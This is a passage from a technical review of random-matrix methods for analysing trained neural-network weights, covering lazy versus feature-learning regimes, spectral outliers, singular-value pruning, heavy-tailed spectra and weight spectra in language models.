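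They say the tests missed this because one layer of a lazy network carries little of what the network has learned, and because ΔW is so small next to W0 that the randomness of W0 hides it. They suggest running the same tests on ΔW instead. In the lazy network, ΔW was also mostly random, and the gaps between its singular values followed the Wigner surmise. But its spectrum did not have the Marchenko-Pastur shape, and the singular vectors with the largest singular values were clearly not Gaussian.

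The BBP formulas show how much examining ΔW instead of W can help. Suppose W0 is square with a bulk that ends at 2, and ΔW is a signal of strength 0.5 plus independent noise a tenth the size of W0. In the full matrix W, the signal is below the threshold of 1, so it produces no outlier. In ΔW, the noise bulk ends at 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, so the signal produces an outlier at 0.52. The squared overlap of the outlier's singular vector with the signal is 0.96.

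The remedy requires the initial weights, which someone with only the finished network doesn't have. It can also fail, because some learned weights look like noise. In Thamm and colleagues' example of a student that perfectly copies a random teacher, the change in weights, ΔW, is the difference between two unrelated random matrices, so it also passes all three tests of randomness. Its entries are √2 times as large as the initial weights, which shows that training replaced the weights entirely, but no test of randomness can show what the network learned.

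Thamm and colleagues reply that the method depends on the data, and that for image classification the rule the network learns fits into a low-rank matrix, which stands out from noise. They leave open how far this extends to other kinds of task.

The singular-vector test has a narrower version of the same problem. In many teacher-student experiments, β is a random direction, so its entries look Gaussian. If a network learns such a β, the spectrum can show a clear outlier whose singular vector points along β but still passes the test for randomness. The test only detects directions whose entries, measured over individual neurons or pixels, don't look Gaussian.

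### Removing the random part

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested whether the same kind of network could do without its random-looking bulk. One copy, trained at α = 1, reached 53 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another, trained lazily at α = 15, reached 44 percent. They then set the smallest singular values in the three hidden layers to zero.

Removing the smallest 20 percent barely changed the accuracy of the network trained at α = 1 but significantly reduced the lazy network's. The lazy network lost a larger share of its accuracy at every level of pruning below 90 percent, where both networks were at chance.

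In a random square matrix, the smallest fifth of the singular values contributes less than 1 percent of the sum of their squares. But the first layer maps 3,072 inputs to 512 neurons, so its singular values lie closer together and the smallest fifth contributes about 10 percent. Much of the damage may come from that layer.

In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two networks with four hidden layers, freezing the first two layers of one at their random initial weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5 percent accuracy and the partly frozen one 46 percent. They then deleted enough singular values from the first two layers of each network to remove 80 percent of their sum. The fully trained network still had 50 percent accuracy, while the partly frozen one fell to chance.

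The later layers of a lazy network learn to use the particular random features that the earlier layers provide, so removing some of those features breaks what the later layers have learned. The network therefore depends on its random weights even though they contain nothing learned. In a network that has learned features, the later layers rely mostly on a few strong directions.

Pruning could thus serve as another test of the regime. It needs labelled data to measure the accuracy, but not the initial weights.

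### Outliers with other causes

Outliers can also appear without any learning. The simplest cause is a non-zero mean, since adding the same small number to every weight is enough to produce an outlier. Some initialisation schemes could give the weights a non-zero mean before training starts. Randomly shuffling the entries of the matrix tests for this, because it destroys any learned direction but keeps the mean. An outlier that survives the shuffle comes from the mean.

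Kernel matrices have more sources of false positives, and Wang and colleagues found that some have outliers before any training. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) identifies the sources of the conjugate kernel's outliers in a network with one hidden layer.

One source is the activation function. Suppose the inputs are pure Gaussian noise with length close to 1. The similarity x·x′ of two unrelated inputs averages zero, but its square averages 1/d. If a share q of the activation function's variance is quadratic, this adds about q/d to every entry of the kernel. Over n examples, a constant of that size produces an eigenvalue of about

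$$q\,\frac nd .$$

A second outlier of nearly the same size arises because the average activation depends on the length of the input, which varies slightly between examples. Neither outlier contains information about a task.

Cranston and colleagues demonstrated this with 6,000 noise inputs of dimension 1,000, a width of 1,000 and a cosine activation with no linear part. For such an activation, the outliers appear if q·n/d exceeds $\sqrt{n/N}$, which is 2.4 here. With one cosine, q·n/d was 1.8 and the spectrum had no outliers. With a slower cosine, q·n/d was 4.0 and two outliers appeared close to their predicted positions. These outliers never appear if the linear part of the activation is at least as large as the quadratic part, as it is for the common GELU activation after centring.

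The data can also produce outliers. Cranston and colleagues studied the XOR problem, in which inputs form four clouds around the origin and opposite clouds share a label, so no straight boundary separates the two labels. They used 5,000 examples, 15,000 input dimensions and 15,000 ReLU neurons with random weights. When the cloud centres were 6 noise standard deviations from the origin, the kernel had two outliers. Their eigenvectors identified the four clouds but had no overlap with the labels, so a linear classifier could not use them to solve the problem.

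When the centres were moved out to 35 standard deviations, two more outliers appeared, and the eigenvector of one matched the labels. So an outlier's eigenvector can match the labels even in an untrained network. This requires an activation function with a quadratic part, and it did not happen with tanh.

Training on one task can produce the same effect for a task the network has never seen. Cranston and colleagues trained a 20-layer network for 50 steps to tell apart two classes of CIFAR images. By then, its test accuracy was 80.4 percent and its first weight matrix had outliers. They used that matrix to compute a conjugate kernel on the XOR inputs, with the centres back at 6 standard deviations. The kernel now had four outliers, and the eigenvector of one was almost perfectly aligned with the XOR labels.

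They take this as a sign that outliers in the weights can make a network's nonlinear features usable. It also means that alignment between a kernel and some labels does not prove that the network learned those labels.

Data and the activation function can affect a weight matrix only through training, so an outlier in a matrix that was initialized randomly with mean zero shows that training changed it. The change may still be of little use. In Demir and Doğan's work, SGD produced outliers made of noise, and a network that Ba and colleagues trained with a modest step size had an outlier but could do no better than a linear model.

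### When the bulk moves

Weight decay shrinks all the weights, and with them the bulk of the spectrum, so comparing the trained spectrum with the initial edge can miss a learned direction. This happens in the copying model of Park and colleagues.

One solution is to fit the law to the matrix as it is now. Staats and colleagues did this for language models, some of whose matrices had shrunk a lot, by estimating the variance from the entries of each matrix. Large outliers inflate this estimate. In a 512 × 512 matrix whose bulk ends at 2, the squared singular values of the bulk add up to 512. Five outliers at 10 add another 500, which nearly doubles the estimated variance and moves the estimated edge to 2.8. Any learned direction with a singular value between 2 and 2.8 would then count as noise.

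Thamm and colleagues avoid this by fitting the variance to the shape of the bulk. But this adds a free parameter, and the more flexible curve can hide some of the change that the fit is meant to detect. They also tested whether the tail of the spectrum, formed by the largest singular values, follows a power law.

### Measures that use data

If inputs are available, one can measure the activations directly. Nam and colleagues do this by diagonalising the feature map, the function that takes an input to the activations of the last hidden layer. They run a sample of inputs through the network, average the product of the activations of every pair of neurons, and compute the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Each eigenvector defines a weighted sum of the activations, which is a function of the input, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the activations vary along that eigenvector.

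From this they plot how quickly the eigenvalues fall off, how many of the functions the output layer uses, and how well the leading functions can express the true labels. The first two describe the regime. The third describes how good the features are and can be computed on test inputs.

One measure of richness compares the activations just before the output layer with the outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when the activations vary only along the few directions that the outputs need, which is the extreme of the rich regime. With 100 classes, a perfectly rich network would use only about 100 directions, however many neurons it had. VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, has 4,096 neurons in its last hidden layer. On CIFAR-100 with batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, it scored 0.073, used 100 directions and reached 72.0 percent test accuracy. Without batch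 normalisation, it scored 0.66 and reached 21.7 percent.

Nam and colleagues then varied the output scale and compared their measure with the similarity between the kernel before and after training:

| Output scale α | Test accuracy | Nam and colleagues' measure (0 = richest) | Similarity to the initial kernel (lower = more change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.7% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.11 | 0.04 |
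| 20 | 88.3% | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Their measure follows α, while the similarity to the initial kernel does not. In their weight-decay experiment, the kernel changed greatly although the network had learned nothing, so kernel similarity wrongly suggested richness. Their measure rose from 0.59 to 1.0, which correctly indicates no richness.

For a last layer of 1,000 neurons and 10 classes, the measure takes on the order of ten million operations once the activations are available, whereas the computation for NTK measures grows with the total number of parameters. But it covers only the last hidden layer and assumes roughly balanced classes. It also doesn't depend on whether the features are useful. An 18-layer image classifier scored 0.031 when trained on true labels and 0.034 when trained on completely shuffled labels.

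### Are two regimes enough?

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that the division into lazy and rich is too coarse. They measure how easily the clouds of activations produced by each class's inputs can be separated. They project the activations onto a random subspace and check whether a flat boundary can still split the classes into two arbitrary groups. The fewer dimensions the subspace needs, the higher the network's manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes divided by that number of dimensions.

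The capacity depends mainly on two properties of the clouds, their effective radius R relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and their effective dimension D:

$$\text{capacity}\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

With radius R = 1 and dimension D = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the dimension raises it to 0.4, and halving the radius raises it to 0.5, so a network can improve its representation by reducing either one. In simulations with one hidden layer, moving from lazy to moderately rich training reduced both. Still richer training reduced the dimension further, but the radius grew again.

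In a classification version of Ba and colleagues' setting, Chou and colleagues proved that capacity after one gradient step rises with the learning rate, and that test accuracy rises with capacity. In their simulations, capacity also distinguished degrees of richness better than weight change or kernel-label alignment did.

Comparing weights before and after training can miss differences in the networks' representations, as an experiment with recurrent networks shows. These networks process a sequence step by step using the same weights. Chou and colleagues trained networks of 300 neurons on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. Earlier work had found that networks whose initial weight matrix has low rank change their weights more, and had concluded that they train more richly. Chou and colleagues confirmed that capacity rose more in these networks. But all the networks finished with about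 the same capacity, and the low-rank ones improved more because they had started with worse representations. In the final representations, the low-rank networks had clouds with a larger radius and a smaller dimension.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares rich and lazy networks on an XOR task with part of the input range left out of training. The rich network ignored irrelevant inputs, learned a low-dimensional representation and gave correct answers in the missing region. The lazy network, which mapped its inputs to nearly unrelated random directions, did not.

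Richer training doesn't always help on a new task. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with different output scales, then fitted a new linear output layer for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. As training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved at first and then dropped sharply in the richest networks. As it dropped, the radius of the CIFAR-100 clouds grew in VGG-11, and their dimension grew in ResNet-18.

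## Do heavy-tailed spectra mean more feature learning?

The tests for randomness treat a trained weight matrix as a random bulk plus a few outliers. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this description fits small, older networks but not large modern ones. In large networks they find a heavy tail, where the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ thin out gradually and no edge separates noise from signal. They attribute the tail to training and expect it in every large, well-trained network.

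If heavy-tailed spectra do reflect feature learning, the shape of the tail could measure how well a network has learned, without any data. Among networks of the same kind, it does often track quality. But a few large gradient steps can also create a heavy tail, and some networks with heavy tails predict very badly.

### From outliers to a tail

Martin and Mahoney first compared an old network with a newer one. They retrained LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits from the 1990s. In one of its layers, the Marchenko-Pastur law fitted the eigenvalues well up to an edge at 3.5, and clear outliers lay between 5 and 25. They found no good Marchenko-Pastur fit for a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights in AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012.

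They arranged the spectra they saw into five phases, plus a degenerate sixth:

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like | Where they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits everything | Untrained weights; very large batches |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues lie just past the edge | LeNet5, next to its clear outliers |
| Bulk plus outliers | Some eigenvalues lie far past a sharp edge | LeNet5 |
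| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the bulk trails off | AlexNet, first fully connected layer |
| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko-Pastur curve fits | AlexNet, the other fully connected layers |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | Extreme weight decay |

In the heavy-tailed phase, the learned part of the weight matrix dominates the random part. Martin and Mahoney compare the learned part to a random matrix whose entries have a heavy-tailed distribution. They use this analogy because they have no direct model of the strong correlations among the weights, and they don't claim that the weights themselves follow that distribution.

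The phases describe a series of networks better than a single training run. To produce all the phases, Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 many times with different batch sizes. As the batch size fell from 500 to 2, the spectra went from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose. This shows that the tail and the accuracy both depend on batch size, but not that the tail reflects better features.

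### Fitting the exponent

A power-law tail means that the density of eigenvalues at size ℓ falls as

$$\rho(\ell)\propto \ell^{-\zeta}.$$

Most papers write α for the exponent ζ, but here α is the output scale. A smaller ζ means a heavier tail. Doubling ℓ halves the number of eigenvalues beyond it at ζ = 2, but cuts that number to an eighth at ζ = 4.

Martin and Mahoney first plot the histogram with both axes logarithmic, where a power law is a straight line. They then apply a standard method by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. For a given cutoff $\ell_{\min}$ with k eigenvalues above it, the best-fitting exponent is approximately

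$$\zeta = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_i \ln(\ell_i/\ell_{\min})}.$$

If the eigenvalues above the cutoff have a geometric mean 1.65 times the cutoff, the average logarithm of their ratio to the cutoff is 0.5 and ζ is 3. The method fits the curve at many cutoffs and keeps the cutoff where the curve lies closest to the data.

They fitted power laws to the spectra of 24 layers of pretrained image classifiers and 82 layers of language-processing networks. More than 80 percent of the exponents were between 2 and 4. They also compared the power law with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a lognormal and a truncated power law, which follows a power law at first and then falls off exponentially. The power law or its truncated version fitted best in every image classifier layer.

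Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, then examined hundreds of pretrained models and found that power-law measures were better than measures based only on the size of the weights at separating well-trained from poorly trained models and at ranking models within a series of the same architecture. One of these measures multiplies each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over layers. The comparisons work within a family of similar networks, but comparing exponents across architectures is not very informative.

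The open-source program WeightWatcher applies this method, and its users interpret the exponents by rules of thumb. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 as the range for a well-regularised layer, with smaller exponents suggesting overfitting and larger ones too little training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), whose team monitored its language model's exponents during fine-tuning, gives 2 to 6. Martin and Mahoney warn that the estimator works reasonably well only for exponents from about 1.5 to 3.5, so fitted values in much of the 2-to-6 range are unreliable.

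### Is the tail really a power law?

Thamm and colleagues tested whether the power law fits the data well, not only whether it fits better than other candidates. They used the Hill estimator to compute the local slope of the cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes, which should be constant along a power-law tail. They also drew 2,500 artificial samples from each fitted power law and checked how often a sample deviated from the law at least as much as the real eigenvalues did. They rejected the power law if this happened less than 5 percent of the time, or if a truncated power law fitted significantly better.

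Six of their eight matrices came from AlexNet and VGG19, which Martin and Mahoney had also fitted. The two groups got the same exponents:

| Layer | Fitted exponent, both groups | p-value | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second | 2.25 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third | 3.02 | 0.999 | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first dense layer | 2.27 | 0.0011 | Rejected |
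| VGG19, second | 2.19 | 0.0007 | Rejected |
| VGG19, third | 2.07 | 0.059 | Rejected, because the truncated law fits better |

Of the other two weight matrices, the one from a convolutional layer passed and the one from a fully connected layer failed. In VGG19's third dense layer, the local exponent from the Hill estimator was about one for intermediate eigenvalues and about two for the largest, so no single exponent describes the tail. Thamm and colleagues agree that the spectra have heavy tails, but they regard the exponent as a heuristic for comparing spectra, not a property of the tail. They also doubt that trained weights belong to the family of heavy-tailed random matrices.

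This result weakens Martin and Mahoney's explanation more than their predictions. The four largest matrices, with 4,096 singular values each, all failed the power-law test, perhaps partly because a test can detect smaller deviations when it has more data. A fitted exponent can be useful even if the power law is slightly wrong. But if the tail does not follow a power law, the exponent depends on where the fit begins, and two networks with the same exponent can have different spectra.

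### Heavy tails without good predictions

Wang and colleagues compared four training methods, and the network with a heavy-tailed weight spectrum had the lowest test error. To test whether the tail was the cause, they drew a network's initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values. After training with SGD, this network had a heavy-tailed spectrum, but its R² was −0.48, which is worse than always guessing the average label (an R² of 0). The network trained with Adam from ordinary initial weights had an R² of 0.79, where 1 means perfect predictions.

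Wang and colleagues then used a teacher with five hidden directions, so they could check what was in the tail. They trained networks with gradient descent, SGD and Adam, and again only Adam produced a heavy tail. For each network, they took the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ with the 100 largest eigenvalues and measured the angles between their span and the span of the teacher's five directions. The two spaces aligned strongly only in the Adam network, which also predicted best. They conclude that a heavy tail helps when its directions align with the teacher's, and they expect teachers with many directions to produce heavier tails.

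Training on a target that depends on only one direction of the input can also produce a heavy tail. Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, trained a network with 1,500 hidden neurons on such a single-index target with 1,000 input dimensions. Every step used the whole training set, so the heavy tail could not have come from small-batch noise, the usual explanation in earlier theories.

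The process starts with a large first step that creates an outlier. Ordinary gradient descent needed a learning rate of about 2,000 for this, but Adam needed only about 0.1, because its first step moves every weight by about the same amount η, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Since the first gradient is nearly rank one, so is the pattern of signs, and the step adds a signal of strength about $\eta\sqrt{Nd}$. For initial weights with standard deviation 1, the BBP threshold is $(Nd)^{1/4}$, which puts the smallest sufficient learning rate at

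$$\eta\approx (Nd)^{-1/4} = (1{,}500\times 1{,}000)^{-1/4}\approx 0.03.$$

This rough estimate fits the experiments, in which one Adam step produced an outlier at η = 0.1 but none at η = 0.01.

Further steps spread the outlier into a tail. With Adam at η = 0.2, the spectrum had one outlier after the first step, the edge of the bulk began to disappear by step 5, and a heavy tail was emerging by step 50. These changes follow the order of Martin and Mahoney's phases within a single run. The tail appeared much sooner at higher learning rates, taking under 10 steps at η = 1, about 10,000 at η = 0.1, and about a million at η = 0.01.

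A heavy tail can appear long before the network has fitted its data, so it isn't a sign that training is complete. Kothapalli and colleagues also found heavy tails in two standard image classifiers after 10 full-batch Adam steps. In their main experiment, the tail cannot consist of separate learned features, because the teacher has only one direction to learn.

They also measured how the tail relates to test error, using 8,000 examples and 10 steps. For Adam with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, the exponent was between 2 and 2.5, and heavier tails went with lower test error. At learning rates above 100, the exponent fell below 1.8 and heavier tails no longer went with lower test error. At learning rates between 1 and 100, the Hill estimate of the exponent stayed about the same while another estimate kept falling. The large outlier seems to have distorted the Hill estimate.

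### A model that separates signal from noise

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime*, derive the trained spectrum for a network with one hidden layer whose activation function is the square. After centring, its output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{(w_j\cdot x)^2-\lVert w_j\rVert^2}{d}=\frac{x^\top S\,x-\operatorname{Tr}S}{\sqrt d},\qquad S=\frac{W^\top W}{\sqrt{Nd}}.$$

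In this model, the network's output depends on the weights only through S, so the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ determine it completely. The teacher has the same form, with a matrix S* whose eigenvalues are $\sqrt d\, i^{-r}$ for i = 1, 2, 3, …, so it has many hidden directions of decreasing importance. The labels are noisy, and weight decay of strength λ penalises the sum of the eigenvalues of S.

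At the minimum of the loss, the eigenvalues of S follow a simple recipe:

1. Take the teacher's matrix and add symmetric random noise, S* + δZ, where Z has a bulk from −2 to 2. The number δ summarises the effect of label noise and limited data.
2. Subtract a constant c, which weight decay raises, from every eigenvalue.
3. Set any eigenvalue that is now negative to zero.

The first step is a BBP problem. A teacher eigenvalue s larger than δ produces an outlier at s + δ²/s, and smaller eigenvalues are hidden in the bulk, which ends at 2δ. The test error then has three parts: noise the network has fitted, which is the part of the bulk that remains after the subtraction; teacher directions hidden in the bulk; and errors in the directions the network learned.

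Take d = 800 and r = 1, so that the teacher's eigenvalues are 28.3, 14.1, 9.4 and so on. Let the label noise have variance 0.5, about 15 percent of the signal's, and let the weight decay be a negligible 1/800. Defilippis and colleagues' equations then give roughly these values, with an error of 100 percent for a network that has learned nothing:

| Training examples | Outliers (learned directions) | Nonzero eigenvalues in the bulk (fitted noise) | Test error |
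|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | a few | 100% |
| 19,400 | 8 | 85 | 30% |
| 120,000 | 15 | 300 | 57% |
| 1,280,000 | 100 | 350 | 5% |

With 100 examples, the noise hides all of the teacher's directions. Between 19,400 and 120,000 examples, the network learns more of them, but its test error nearly doubles because it starts to fit the label noise. About three quarters of the error at 120,000 examples comes from the bulk. Counting only outliers would wrongly suggest that the network had improved.

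At 120,000 examples, raising the weight decay λ to about 1.5 pushes c to the edge of the bulk and removes all the fitted noise. The test error drops to about 9 percent, and the number of outliers rises to about 27, because a network that fits less noise also has a smaller δ. Weight decay that is much too strong sets every eigenvalue to zero, which matches Martin and Mahoney's rank collapse.

A heavy tail appears when the data are so plentiful that the noise is small compared with nearly all of the teacher's eigenvalues. The learned spectrum is then a slightly perturbed copy of the teacher's. Since the number of teacher eigenvalues above ℓ is proportional to $\ell^{-1/r}$, the density falls with exponent

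$$\zeta=1+\frac1r.$$

When weight decay is set to its best value, the spectrum goes from having a few outliers to having a heavy tail as the amount of data grows, while the test error falls. Defilippis and colleagues interpret this as support for Martin and Mahoney's link between heavy tails and good generalisation.

The formula also explains why exponents are hard to compare across tasks. A network that has perfectly learned a teacher with r = 1 ends with an exponent of 2, while one that has perfectly learned a teacher with r = 2/3 ends with 2.5. The difference comes from the tasks, not from how well each network was trained.

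The results rest on a conjecture that formulas proved for fixed ratios of n to d² also hold at other sample sizes. Test errors in simulations with up to 800 input dimensions agreed closely with the predictions. The model describes only the minimum of the loss, so it does not explain the tails that large steps produce within ten updates. In this model, noise goes into the bulk and a power-law tail is learned signal, whereas in Kothapalli and colleagues' experiment most of the tail has no counterpart in the teacher. The exponent cannot distinguish the two cases, so one has to compare the singular vectors with the target, as Wang and colleagues did, or remove part of the tail and measure whether test error rises.

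### Why the spectrum can still predict quality

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, start from the marginal likelihood, a standard statistical score for a model. It is the probability that the model would produce the observed labels if its weights were drawn at random from a prior distribution. They apply it to the network's last layer, treating the trained features as given. Computing the score normally requires the training data. They show that the data aren't needed if the last layer fits the labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, because those weights already reflect how the features relate to the labels.

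For the best choice of prior, the negative logarithm of the score is, up to a constant,

$$\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of } W^\top W}{\text{geometric mean of the same eigenvalues}},$$

where W is the last layer's weight matrix and lower values are better. Four equal eigenvalues give 0. Eigenvalues of 16, 1, 1 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 4.75 and a geometric mean of 2, which gives 0.43. The minimum therefore occurs when all eigenvalues are equal. This happens when the conjugate kernel is proportional to the products of the labels, which is also the case of perfect kernel-label alignment. So the score does measure the quality of the learned features, but taken by itself it favours an even spectrum over a heavy-tailed one.

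Accounting for the tails requires a formula for the whole spectrum, which *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) supplies. Its distribution has heavy tails even when the individual weights do not, as Martin and Mahoney had observed in real networks. Far out in the tail, the distribution behaves as a power of ℓ multiplied by $e^{-\beta\ell}$, so it has an exponential cutoff, unlike the pure power law that Thamm and colleagues rejected.

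A second parameter, κ, shapes the spectrum, and Wilson and colleagues define heaviness as κ/β. They prove that, for fixed κ, the score has a single optimal heaviness, so a tail can be too heavy or too light. At this optimum, the score improves as κ grows.

The theorem doesn't support a general rule that heavier tails are better. In this family, β only sets the scale of the eigenvalues, so changing κ/β at fixed κ rescales the spectrum without changing its shape. If β rises in step with κ, as it does at the optimum, a larger κ makes the tail thinner relative to the average eigenvalue.

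In an image classifier trained for 200 epochs, test error was lowest when κ/β reached the predicted optimum and rose as training continued. In two language models, κ/β reached its optimum early, and the models kept improving as κ grew. For the image classifiers, however, the strength of the prior had to be set using the epoch with the lowest test error, so this check was not independent of the test data.

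Their score for finished networks uses only the last layer's weights. Its rank correlation with test accuracy was −0.71 across a large collection of image classifiers, and −0.66 and −0.77 in two families of language models. It failed for image classifiers that apply dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, just before the last layer. It also failed for vision transformers, where the older power-law measures did equally badly.

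## What do the weights of language models and other large networks show?

Theory predicts weight spectra mostly for small networks with simple targets. A language model has dozens of layers, each with several weight matrices, and random-matrix tests give different results for different matrices in the same model.

A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in a text, and each of its blocks updates these vectors with an attention part and a feedforward part. In attention, the query and key matrices produce vectors whose inner products determine how much each position draws on the others. The value matrix determines what information passes between positions, and the attention-output matrix maps the result back into the running vector. The feedforward part expands each vector with an up-projection matrix, applies a nonlinearity, and shrinks it again with a down-projection matrix.

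### Which matrices depart from randomness

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats and colleagues compared the Marchenko-Pastur law with the weight spectra of pretrained BERT, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Pythia with about 410 million parameters.

In all three models, the query matrices had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the random law. The key and value matrices that Staats and colleagues examined in Pythia and Llama also had clear outliers. In Pythia, the value matrix in block 20 developed many more large singular values than the one in block 2, which they attribute to stronger gradients near the output.

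To test whether the outliers were related to the data, they ran text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of the activations entering each layer. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the activations vary most. For each right singular vector of the weight matrix, they recorded its largest overlap with any of these eigenvectors. For a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.12.

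Overlaps were low for singular vectors inside the bulk and much higher for those outside it, above 0.5 in one of BERT's up-projection matrices. The attention-output matrix in block 10 of Pythia had no outliers and no notable overlap.

Gradient descent would produce some of this agreement on almost any labels. Every weight update is a product with the incoming activations as one factor, so training pulls the right singular vectors towards directions where the activations are large. The overlap is evidence that training shaped these parts of the spectrum, but not that the result is useful.

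In a snapshot of Pythia taken after 1,000 gradient updates, every type of matrix in block 10 already had overlap between the activations and the singular vectors with the largest singular values. The attention-output matrix later lost this overlap, while the query, key and value matrices gained more. A matrix that looks random at the end of training may therefore have had learned structure earlier. The pattern also varies between blocks, since the attention-output matrix of block 15 kept some overlap to the end.

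### Small singular values

The up- and down-projection matrices in Pythia, and the up-projection in BERT, also had singular values below the lower edge of the bulk. The corresponding singular vectors also overlapped with the activations.

The shape of these matrices makes such low outliers possible. BERT's up-projection turns 768 activations into 3,072. With random weights scaled so that the mean squared singular value is 1, its bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5. If training made the layer ignore one input direction completely, that direction would have a singular value of 0, well below the bulk. In a square matrix the bulk reaches down to 0, so the same change would not produce an outlier. A rectangular matrix can therefore show which directions training has suppressed as well as which it has amplified.

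Staats and colleagues then tested how much the model depends on each part of the spectrum. They sorted the singular values of each matrix by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in all matrices of one type. They measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among.

In Pythia, removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily as the removed singular values got smaller. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. But for the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth hurt more than removing a tenth from the middle. This is surprising because the smallest tenth contributes so little to the sum of squared singular values, only about 3 percent in a random matrix with the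 shape of BERT's up-projection.

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Staats and colleagues report that removing the singular values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk. They also propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how small singular values can carry more information than larger ones.

### Pruning before and after fine-tuning

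Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models need their small singular values. Staats and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular task. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed one tenth of the singular values either before or after fine-tuning.

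Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, which stayed within the variation between five random seeds. Removing them after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply. In the conference version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning. Removing the largest tenth seriously reduced accuracy whether it was done before or after fine-tuning.

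Staats and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, and warned that compressing a model after safety training could erase that training. The experiment supports the warning better than the explanation. Fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing singular values beforehand, but not from removing them afterwards. The same results would therefore appear if the small singular values had already mattered before fine-tuning, as they did in Pythia's feedforward matrices without any fine-tuning.

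*Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small project published on GitHub, repeated this kind of removal on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. It found that the smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning but mattered less after longer training.

### When the whole bulk changes

Staats and colleagues fitted the random-matrix law to each trained matrix separately, so a spectral bulk that had only shrunk would still match it. In other large networks, the bulk also changes shape.

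When Lauditi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a few outliers separated from the bulk of the weight spectrum, and the bulk stayed in place. They then trained a ResNet18 image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The test loss began to fall after about 100,000 images. Over the run, the bulk of a hidden layer's spectrum shifted towards smaller values and a tail grew beyond its upper edge.

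The change was more pronounced in GPT-like language models with six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536. After training on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, their spectra no longer looked like a fixed bulk with a few outliers.

Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs is responsible. Each output produces its own error signal, so a network with ten outputs can update its weights in about ten independent directions. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 here, while a typical hidden layer in these experiments had a width of 768, so the updates can change every direction at once.

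They illustrate this with a linear network that takes one gradient step on unlimited data. With d inputs, N hidden neurons and C outputs, the hidden weights become

$$W_1 = W_0 + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt C}\,A B,$$

where A is the N × C matrix of initial output weights and B is the C × d matrix that the network is supposed to learn. Both are random and, like W0, have entries of variance 1. The strength θ grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the output scale, so it is close to zero in the kernel regime. The factor $1/\sqrt C$ keeps the total size of the update the same however many outputs there are.

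If N is much larger than d, all the eigenvalues of $W_0^\top W_0/N$ are close to 1. The step adds a second random matrix, $\theta^2B^\top B/C$, whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. The upper edge moves to

$$1+\theta^2\left(1+\sqrt{d/C}\right)^2.$$

With d = 1,000 and θ = 1, the formula and its counterpart for the lower edge give:

| Outputs | Eigenvalues that move | Where they end up |
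|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 82 to 122 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7 to 18.3 |
| 1,000 | All 1,000 | 1 to 5 |
| 4,000 | All 1,000 | 1.25 to 3.25 |

With ten outputs, the step produces ten large outliers and leaves the other 990 eigenvalues in place. With 1,000 or more outputs, the same total signal is spread over every direction, so the whole spectrum moves but a search for outliers would find none.

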